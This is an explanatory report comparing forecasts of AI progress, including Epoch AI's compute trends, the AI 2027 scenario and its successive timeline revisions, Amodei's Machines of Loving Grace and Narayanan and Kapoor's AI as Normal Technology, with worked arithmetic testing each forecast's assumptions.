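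Electricity is harder to arrange quickly. The largest runs of 2025 used over 100 megawatts, and if the trend continues, those of 2030 will need about 10 gigawatts, which only the largest power plants can produce. Epoch AI thought developers could spread a run over several sites and add off-grid gas generators or solar power with batteries, but it was confident only that runs would reach several gigawatts.

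Human-written public text may run out before 2027, because the supply is only 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> tokens and developers had been using 2.7 times as much each year as the year before. Images, video and audio could increase the supply tenfold or more. Models can also generate their own training material, especially in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens for training its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI was unsure how much such material would help in fields where answers are hard to check.

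Chip supply leaves the least room for training compute to keep growing beyond 2030. The total computing power of installed AI chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, only about half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI did not see this as an obstacle because a leading run used 2.5% of the installed total. But if both trends continued for five years and runs did not get longer, that share would rise to 40% if training compute grew 4-fold a year, and to more than 100% if it grew 5-fold. Growth in training compute could therefore just about continue at this pace until 2030, but not much longer unless chip production sped up.

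Epoch AI was more careful about what this compute would achieve. It extended trends in benchmark scores, because more compute usually brings further improvement once models begin to improve on a benchmark, and predicted that AI could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027. GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved FrontierMath's hardest tier by September 2026. However, differences in training compute accounted for only 45% of the variation in individual models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

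Epoch AI did not claim to know when AI would match people at every intellectual task. Existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and a task has no trend to extend until models begin to improve at it. Epoch AI gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem without help, which it thought might or might not happen before 2030. No benchmark trend from 2025 would have let a forecaster predict OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026.

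## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 extended existing trends, but those trends could steepen if AI systems did much of the AI research themselves. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast built on that possibility, is a story about an American company that automates its AI research during 2027 and soon has systems far beyond human ability. The story has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down.

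A scenario forecast like this describes one possible future as a dated sequence of events. Unlike a date from a survey, it can show how one event might lead to another. But even a good scenario is unlikely to come true in full. If each of ten events has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance.

The date in AI 2027 is the single year its authors thought most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a system arrives before 2027, 20% that it arrives in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 43% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029.

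### Kokotajlo's forecast of 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, had tried the method before. In 2021 he published *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of 2022 to 2026. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. Most stories are planned backwards from an ending, which he wanted to avoid. He expected real events to diverge quickly from his account.

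The table gives some of his claims. The outcomes come from *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), from *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his later co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, and from Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026).

| Claim | Year in the post | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue repays training costs within about a year | 2023 | Right |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2024 | About right |
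| Companies refine their models instead of training much larger ones | 2024 | Right |
| The US restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | Right, but it happened in 2022 |
| AI plays Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, as well as experts | 2025 | Right, but it happened in 2022 |
| AI assistants do serious paid work | 2026 | Right |
| Growth in chatbot use slows and the hype fades | 2024 | Wrong |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong |
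| AI propaganda surges | 2024 | Much less than he feared |
| The internet splits into separate political territories | 2026 | Wrong |

The 2025 evaluation graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and found 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share that were fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts mean little. But all the wrong claims were speculative, and few people in 2021 were predicting that chatbots would earn back their training costs. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says events stayed closer to his story than he had expected.

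Some of his technical claims were too cautious. He assumed costs would fall somewhat faster than Cotra had forecast, and predicted that training a given model in 2025 would take a tenth of the computation it took in 2020. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, the computation needed actually fell about 240-fold.

Nardo notes that his technical claims mostly held up while his political and cultural ones mostly failed, and finds a similar pattern in *AI 2027*. The scenario had China bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

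### From longer tasks to automated research

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a calculation that began by estimating when METR's time horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder, a system that does the programming work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The company would still need people for "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. A system that also had this ability would be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The AI Futures Project defines SARs as systems so capable that a company would rather have them and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

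AI 2027 estimates the length of each stage by guessing how long people would need without AI, then dividing by a multiplier for how much AI would speed up the work. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The research published with the scenario put the multiplier at about 5 for a superhuman coder and 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Work that would take people four years would then take about ten months with the coder and two months with the SAR.

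The forecasters disagreed about when the first stage would end. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the calculation, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the multiplier. Suppose an SAR is four steps away and each step would take people a year without AI. The multiplier starts at 1.25 and rises as the systems improve. The last column uses the same multipliers but makes each step a third harder than the one before, because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first.

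| Step | Multiplier | Months, equal steps | Months, harder steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Total | | 27.6 | 40.4 |

Without AI's help, the four steps would take 48 months if they were equal and 78 if each were harder than the last. That help saves a lot of time in both cases, but progress speeds up only when the steps are equal. When they get harder, AI's growing help does little more than keep progress steady. The first step takes 9.6 months either way, so observing only that step would not reveal which case applied.

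### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the main targets was a version of the calculation in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the time for *n* doublings is

$$T + 0.9T + 0.9^2T + \dots = 10T\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

This total cannot exceed 10*T*. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, however short it was at the start. The next table shows how long reaching a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) would take from two very different starting points.

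| Horizon today | Doubling every 5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| 3.6 seconds | 105 months | 44 months |

Starting from a time horizon a thousand times shorter delays the predicted date by more than four years if the doubling time is constant, but by only ten months if each doubling is faster than the last. The measured horizon therefore has little effect on the date, which depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. titotal argued that AI 2027 had not justified this shape or properly checked it against METR's past results.

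Eli Lifland, who had led this part of the work, accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but he and his colleagues still thought the curve could steepen. A person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so the later doublings may be easier. A system that could do everything people can do would also have no obvious limit on its horizon. These are reasonable arguments for some steepening, but not for making each doubling 10% shorter than the last, rather than 3% or 20%.

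Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead later moved closer to titotal's position. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that using horizons to predict when coding will be automated has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, and disagreements about the shape of the curve lead to vastly different dates.

They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from this speed-up, since a value of one means AI makes no difference, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI and the remainder doubled every six months, they would work 5 times as fast after 18 months. This method no longer relies on an uncertain horizon, but the speed-up is also uncertain, and employees' own estimates of it have often been unreliable.

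### Later dates, then earlier ones

The published dates are easy to misread because they refer to different milestones. The first is an automated coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using for software. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), then a system that outperforms top experts at virtually every task, which the project calls TED-AI, and then superintelligence.

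| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR (Kokotajlo) | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR (all authors) | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The December dates are central estimates reported in 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, describes the change as a delay from 2027 to the early 2030s. That overstates the change, because the authors' medians were already somewhat later than 2027 when they published the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), full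 automation of coding comes about 3 to 5 years later in the new model than in the old one, in significant part because the new model has AI speeding up research less before that point.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that its numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further, unless AI's own contribution made up for the slowdown. In July they raised their estimate of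 the pace to about 75%, which by the same calculation gives August 2027 to December 2028.

The grade depends on how one combines very different measures. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75% even in February, though the authors thought this a worse guide. The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors estimated that AI's effect on the speed of work was only 17% of what they had predicted. AI companies' revenue, which at least measures real use, was at 80%.

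The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the first revision of that year, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder earlier by about a year and a half, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August their dates moved only slightly earlier. The large change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

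### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This follows if the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80% of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). AI's contribution would then be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability that AI would speed up progress this much by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

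Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 would require employees' productivity to rise almost 4-fold under Greenblatt's assumption about Anthropic, or about 17-fold under Anthropic's own assumption.

The update uses several methods to estimate when an SAR will arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
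| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of these methods rely on information about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Most leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates are too late if that speed-up is large. The date from Davidson's model, by contrast, depends on the assumption that better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

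The AI Futures Model produces many possible futures under different assumptions. The earliest date comes from keeping only those in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Fewer than 40 of 1,000 futures from Kokotajlo's August version would have reached that speed. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the predicted dates later.

Filtering makes sense if the model is sound and only its assumptions were too cautious. But the authors don't know why the model failed, and they consider changes to its structure as well as its inputs. The typical surviving future also assumes that AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026. METR's November results are evidence against this, since its staff found none of the new AI tests designed by models useful. That was only one task, but it is a reason to trust the February date less than the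 others.

### Good updating or an unstable method

Forecasters should revise a forecast a lot when they see evidence they had given less than a 4% chance, so a revision is not in itself a fault. The revisions also share a cause, a change in the authors' estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. They lowered this estimate in December 2025, which moved their dates later, and raised it in November 2026, which moved the dates earlier.

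The method is nevertheless very sensitive to this one number. METR considered total speed-ups from 1.3 to 3 plausible. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, AI alone made progress between 1.24 and 2.6 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.24 would have given much less reason to change the forecast dates. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related point that small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when things happen. According to a statement he quotes, Lifland's median for an SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. Such a large change after one report suggests that the earlier median was not well supported, even if the new one is better.

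Mowshowitz also thinks much of this change should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. The revisions after December 2025 give this criticism some support. Three in a row moved the dates earlier, and a forecaster who takes full account of each piece of evidence should not keep revising in a predictable direction. However, three revisions would all go the same way by chance one time in four.

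The wider forecasting record gives some support to earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had mostly expected too little. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take 6 to 18. However, these forecasts all cover one period of rapid progress, and most concern steps much smaller than full automation of research.

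Some readers who accept that AI progress has sped up still think the November dates are too early. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028 even without a slowdown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who fear an AI takeover think such dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

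### How strong the feedback is

Naam disputes the forecast using evidence from real work. In the original scenario, AI systems complete tasks by late 2026 that would take people months. Naam calculates that these tasks are more than 100 times as long as those AI systems complete with 80% success inside OpenAI and Google. AI 2027 based its figures on METR's tasks and warned that real work might differ. But Naam also finds that the length of tasks AI systems complete with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts. If AI systems still need people to check most of their longer tasks, they will probably speed up research less than their benchmark scores suggest.

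He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. Extra spending does not compound as better AI researchers might, and it stops when investors stop paying. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but spending also pays for experiments, data and staff. Imas and Garicano leave open how much AI contributed, so their result does not rule out METR's guess of 80%, but it does make that guess a weak basis for a forecast that depends on it so heavily.

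Epoch AI's July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, on the difficulty of dividing research among many AI systems, concerns a later stage of the scenario. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must be done one after another, even unlimited researchers can't make the project go more than 10 times as fast unless those steps become quicker. Such a limit would hardly affect a speed-up of 1.7, but it would rule out the multiplier of 25 that *AI 2027* gave to an SAR. An SAR could then still arrive in 2027, with superintelligence following years later instead of within months. AI systems might also do the sequential steps faster than people do, which would raise the limit.

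More open evidence could narrow these disagreements. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complains that METR's redacted report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who is much more alarmed, also wants far more concrete evidence. But the November forecast for an SAR applies only if nobody deliberately slows development. Nardo points out that the AI Futures Project's modelling treats the political response as an outside input instead of predicting it. If governments or companies slow AI development substantially, the lack of an SAR by the end of 2027 might not show whether the forecast was wrong.

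## Arguing from limits about systems beyond human level

*AI 2027* continues past automated research to systems far beyond human ability. There are no results from such systems to extrapolate, and people may be unable to work out what one would do. Anyone who could always predict a strong chess program's moves could play as well as the program by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Vingean uncertainty after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once submitted a story about a mind greater than a human's and was told by the editor that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

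### Predicting the result but not the moves

Forecasters can still know a good deal about a system that outthinks them. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not foresee its moves, but they knew it chose them in order to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which is best, gives each a 5% chance. Another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer makes the same forecast for each program's next move, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

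If Deep Blue makes a move its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should expect to do worse than before, because the program has probably found a better move than those the opponent had considered, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one.

This reasoning depends on knowing the goal, though people can sometimes recognise good design without knowing it. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. From such clues, a forecaster could predict that the machine's builders will gather energy, but not what they will do with it.

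The argument also depends on knowing that the game can be won. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so no machine can beat a person who knows the right moves. A chess program that starts without its queen will probably lose to a grandmaster. In medicine or politics, nobody knows how much better than people a system could be.

Physics sets some of these limits. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *T* days, a forecast that starts with an error *e* stays within a tolerable error *E* for

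$$t = T \log_2 \frac{E}{e} \text{ days}$$

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a mind with unlimited computing power that still has to obey physical laws. Any limit on such a mind also applies to every weaker one, so forecasters can use such limits to set a ceiling on what future systems can do without predicting what developers will build. For example, if the errors in a forecast double daily, measurements a million times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

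### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is a hopeful forecast that starts from limits. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in optimism about AI, though he writes that he usually avoids discussing AI's benefits, partly because AI companies can sound like propagandists. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and his forecast covers the 5 to 10 years after it arrives.

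Amodei defines powerful AI as a system more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and direct people. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on the risks.

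Amodei rejects both the idea that a system beyond human level would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He argues that more intelligence doesn't help where something else is scarce, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five such limits. Cells grow and patients recover at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power. The fifth limit, physical law, is absolute, but Amodei expects such systems to find ways around much of the other four, for example by inventing cell experiments that replace slow animal tests.

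He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

### Testing the steps

Amodei's claim that a few discoveries drive most progress is his own estimate. If those discoveries account for exactly half of progress and the rest of biology keeps its old pace, a tenfold increase in them makes progress only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei avoids this limit by assuming that most other progress follows from the major discoveries. That is plausible for a tool like CRISPR, but other researchers still have to turn each tool into treatments.

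His argument also depends on ingenuity being what limits the number of discoveries. As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of them, that many successful projects had little money, and that scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone saw its use for editing genes. But researchers who have made one discovery also tend to get better laboratories and colleagues, which would help them make another. And a biologist in 1990 would have had to pick CRISPR out from a great many other oddities of bacteria, without the hindsight that makes its promise easy to see now.

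*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) tests whether models can make choices of this kind. Its evaluation, CUSP, uses 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked from four options the method that had worked 79% of the time, the highest rate among six models. When it had to propose a method itself, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the one that had worked. The models' proposals scored higher for feasibility, between 4.8 and 6.0, so the models more often found an approach that might work than the one that did.

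The models did much worse when asked whether a result would appear by a certain date. None was right more than 52.6% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. This is weaker evidence of poor foresight than it seems, because GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on results from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. Wu and colleagues made some of the questions by altering details of real results, which may make them hard for reasons that have little to do with predicting the future.

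The models also predicted dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4. For example, it expected a finding about opioid painkillers to appear in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. Some of this error comes from the choice of questions, which covered only results that did appear, while a forecaster also has to allow for similar ideas that never work. CUSP gives a reason to doubt that a system that can explain a discovery could also have chosen it in advance. It does not refute Amodei, because his powerful AI would be far stronger than GPT-5.4 and could test its ideas in a laboratory.

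Amodei's argument also depends on many discoveries being independent, so that researchers can pursue them at the same time. If each depended on the last, slow experiments would delay every later discovery. Suppose experiments take up a quarter of research time and can't be shortened. Doing everything else ten times as fast would then make progress only 3.1 times as fast, so ten years would bring 31 years of progress.

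Independent projects avoid most of this problem, but the first results still take time. The table assumes that progress keeps its old pace during an initial delay and then becomes ten times as fast.

| Initial delay | Progress after 5 years | Progress after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 years | 100 years |
| 1 year | 41 years | 91 years |
| 3 years | 23 years | 73 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 55 years |

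A delay of a few years would hardly affect the ten-year version of the forecast, but it would make the five-year version wrong. Amodei accepts that there would be such a delay, which is why he doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in one year.

Clinical trials are part of the delay. Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. That is a good reason to expect faster approval of very effective drugs, but effectiveness doesn't shorten a trial when the benefit takes decades to appear. Amodei predicts that lifespans could double to 150 years, and admits that it might not be possible to confirm this within the 5 to 10 years his forecast covers.

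Some of Amodei's predictions go further than the trends he cites. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year and that cuts of 95% or more seem possible. At 2% a year, the rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take 148 years. Life expectancy doubled in the twentieth century mostly because fewer people died early, often in childhood, and preventing those deaths is a very different problem from slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges the difference but still expects the trend to continue.

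### What had happened by late 2026

The systems of late 2026 met parts of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. One part is the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and the clearest sign of it is OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts from October 2026. Where software has checked a proof, readers don't have to trust OpenAI that it is valid, but they still rely on the company's account of how much of the work the model did alone.

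Mathematics is also the field where Amodei's limits matter least, since a proof needs no cells, patients or particle accelerators. In biology, the best-known success is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. Amodei calls it a proof of principle but also a narrow tool, and his forecast requires a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs nearly all research. Kirgis and colleagues ran the closest test of such a researcher, in machine learning, and the original researchers did not find the agents' results good enough.

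Amodei's forecast for biology covers the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that does everything a remote worker can do, better than the most capable people. Recent models completed about half of METR's week-long software tasks, so by that standard powerful AI did not yet exist and the forecast remained untested.

### From capability to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reason from limits, but expect slower change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes what an AI system can do from its power to change the world. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they argue that many limits on that power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

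Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. In software, researchers first develop language models, and companies then build products such as code editors around them. Next, individuals learn to make simple programs with those products. Much later, society may adapt to software that people tailor to themselves. Each stage has its own delays. According to the guide, hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models in the year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

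Amodei accepts many of the same limits, and he expects diminishing returns to intelligence to reduce the effect of AI systems improving themselves. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how quickly AI could find ways around outside limits. But his example is medicine, where the delays after invention are unusually short because, he argues, doctors generally use a drug once it exists. Air traffic control is a better example for Narayanan and Kapoor because replacing it requires many organisations to act together. Their general claim could therefore be right about most of the economy while Amodei is right about medicine.

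AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI spreads slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. New models can't settle this dispute by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow effects even if capabilities advanced quickly, so they wrote that neither the disappointment over GPT-5 nor a breakthrough should change how much support they have. They also examine claims of breakthroughs critically. When Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, *AI as Normal Technology* called the single-prompt claim misleading, citing a disclosure halfway through Google's own post.

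According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his mind considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special set-up in 2025 or 2026. He and his co-author also predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The trained humans could work in teams and use simple automated tools.

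### How much room there is above human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that good human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, meaning the error that remains however well one reasons. A standard measure, the Brier score, shows how this could be true. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event's real chance is *p*, the expected score is

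$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Only the difference of 0.01 comes from poor judgement, and no amount of thinking can remove the other 0.21.

New information can reduce the irreducible error, however. Suppose better polling shows that half of these events really have a 90% chance and the other half 50%. A perfect forecaster's average score then falls from 0.21 to 0.17. The dispute is partly about whether AI can find such information in data that people already have. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, argued that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good as possible at forecasting. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools, data and training, not biology, and that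 the irreducible error can change. They say that enormous amounts of computation give a system little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess.

That reply defends the prediction against Alexander's argument but also makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use AI, a better AI can improve both sides of the comparison. "Simple automated tools" presumably excludes a complete AI forecaster, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not say which tools count as simple.

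Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. This suggests there may be little room for improvement, but the questions were about sport and film revenue, where past results are plentiful. Elections and wars offer much less such data, so a system that reads widely might gain more there.

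### The record of AI forecasters

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes the AI systems that come closest to beating human forecasters. They are usually ordinary models such as Claude or ChatGPT inside software that guides them through a long research process. The spring Metaculus Cup had roughly 50 questions, on topics such as the Nepali election and a possible US attack on Iran. People took the first two places, and an AI system by the start-up Preseen came third. Luck matters a great deal with so few questions, and the same system was 40th partway through the summer contest.

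Alexander extended the trend in Metaculus's scores and added nine months' progress to account for the special software. This gave an estimate of about 31 points for the best AI systems in July, compared with 36 for professional forecasters. A later Astral Codex Ten post rates AI systems as equal to or better than the best people on traditional questions, including those on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Alexander is a party to this dispute, but Wilson's results from the same summer lend some support to his view, since they showed no significant difference between the best AI systems and professionals.

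Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. The tie in 2026 is consistent with that so far, but it can't confirm the prediction, which has no end date.

AI forecasters are already faster and cheaper than human teams, an advantage that the prediction leaves out. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, whereas a team of superforecasters might take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Preseen's founder claimed that the company's system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander thinks such profits could come from betting on hundreds of markets quickly rather than from better judgement about any one of them.

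The systems have also been weaker on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. About a year before Alexander's later post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. Causal questions, such as whether a Democratic win would cause a crash, are harder still, because a bad economy might both help the Democrats win and lead to a crash. The institute is testing causal questions with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

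AI forecasters, like human ones, also tend to underestimate AI progress. Earlier in the summer, leading forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, a forecast Alexander lists as too low. This makes it harder to use AI forecasters to check Amodei's claims. Alexander paid $8 to ask FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

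Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Someone who accepts the 7% from FutureSearch's system and gives a 50% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2030 can give Amodei's claim about infections at most a 14% chance of coming true if powerful AI does exist by then. The system's explanation described the goal as extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so its low figure may partly reflect the same underestimate of AI progress.

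### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test than the one about forecasting, because forecasting contests have clear results. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that many people had expected AI to manipulate elections soon, and that this had not happened. That fits their general view but is weak evidence for the prediction, because it doesn't show how AI systems compare with trained persuaders.

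A direct comparison would also need a definition of acting against one's own interest. A listener who changes their mind in a debate usually loses nothing by it, so an AI system could win more debates than trained speakers without contradicting the prediction. Donating to charity fits a purely financial definition, but many people want to help others and may be glad afterwards that they gave. Someone who hands a password to a fraudster, by contrast, will almost certainly regret it. A fairer experiment would test whether AI systems are better than trained people at getting participants to make choices that the participants later call mistakes.

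## How the forecasts expressed their uncertainty

Amodei gave a range of years, METR gave an interval for its estimate of Anthropic's pace, and *AI 2027* told a story with dated events. Readers need to know what each form leaves out before they can compare such forecasts.

### What each form leaves out

METR gave two ranges for Anthropic's pace. Both allow for noise in the scores, and the wider one also allows for some doubts about the index. Neither shows how far outside the range the true pace might be if it falls outside.

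Cotra's distribution for training compute assigned some probability even to extreme values. But a wide distribution for one input can distract readers from the lack of ranges for others, such as her growth rates.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the dates by which the median expert on its panel gives AGI a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of arriving. These dates describe how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. For example, the median 50% date would be 2050 whether three experts answered 2030, 2050 and 2090 or 2049, 2050 and 2051.

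A scenario such as *AI 2027* leaves out how likely its sequence of events is. A lower bound such as METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is consistent with a true time horizon of either 17 or 500 hours.

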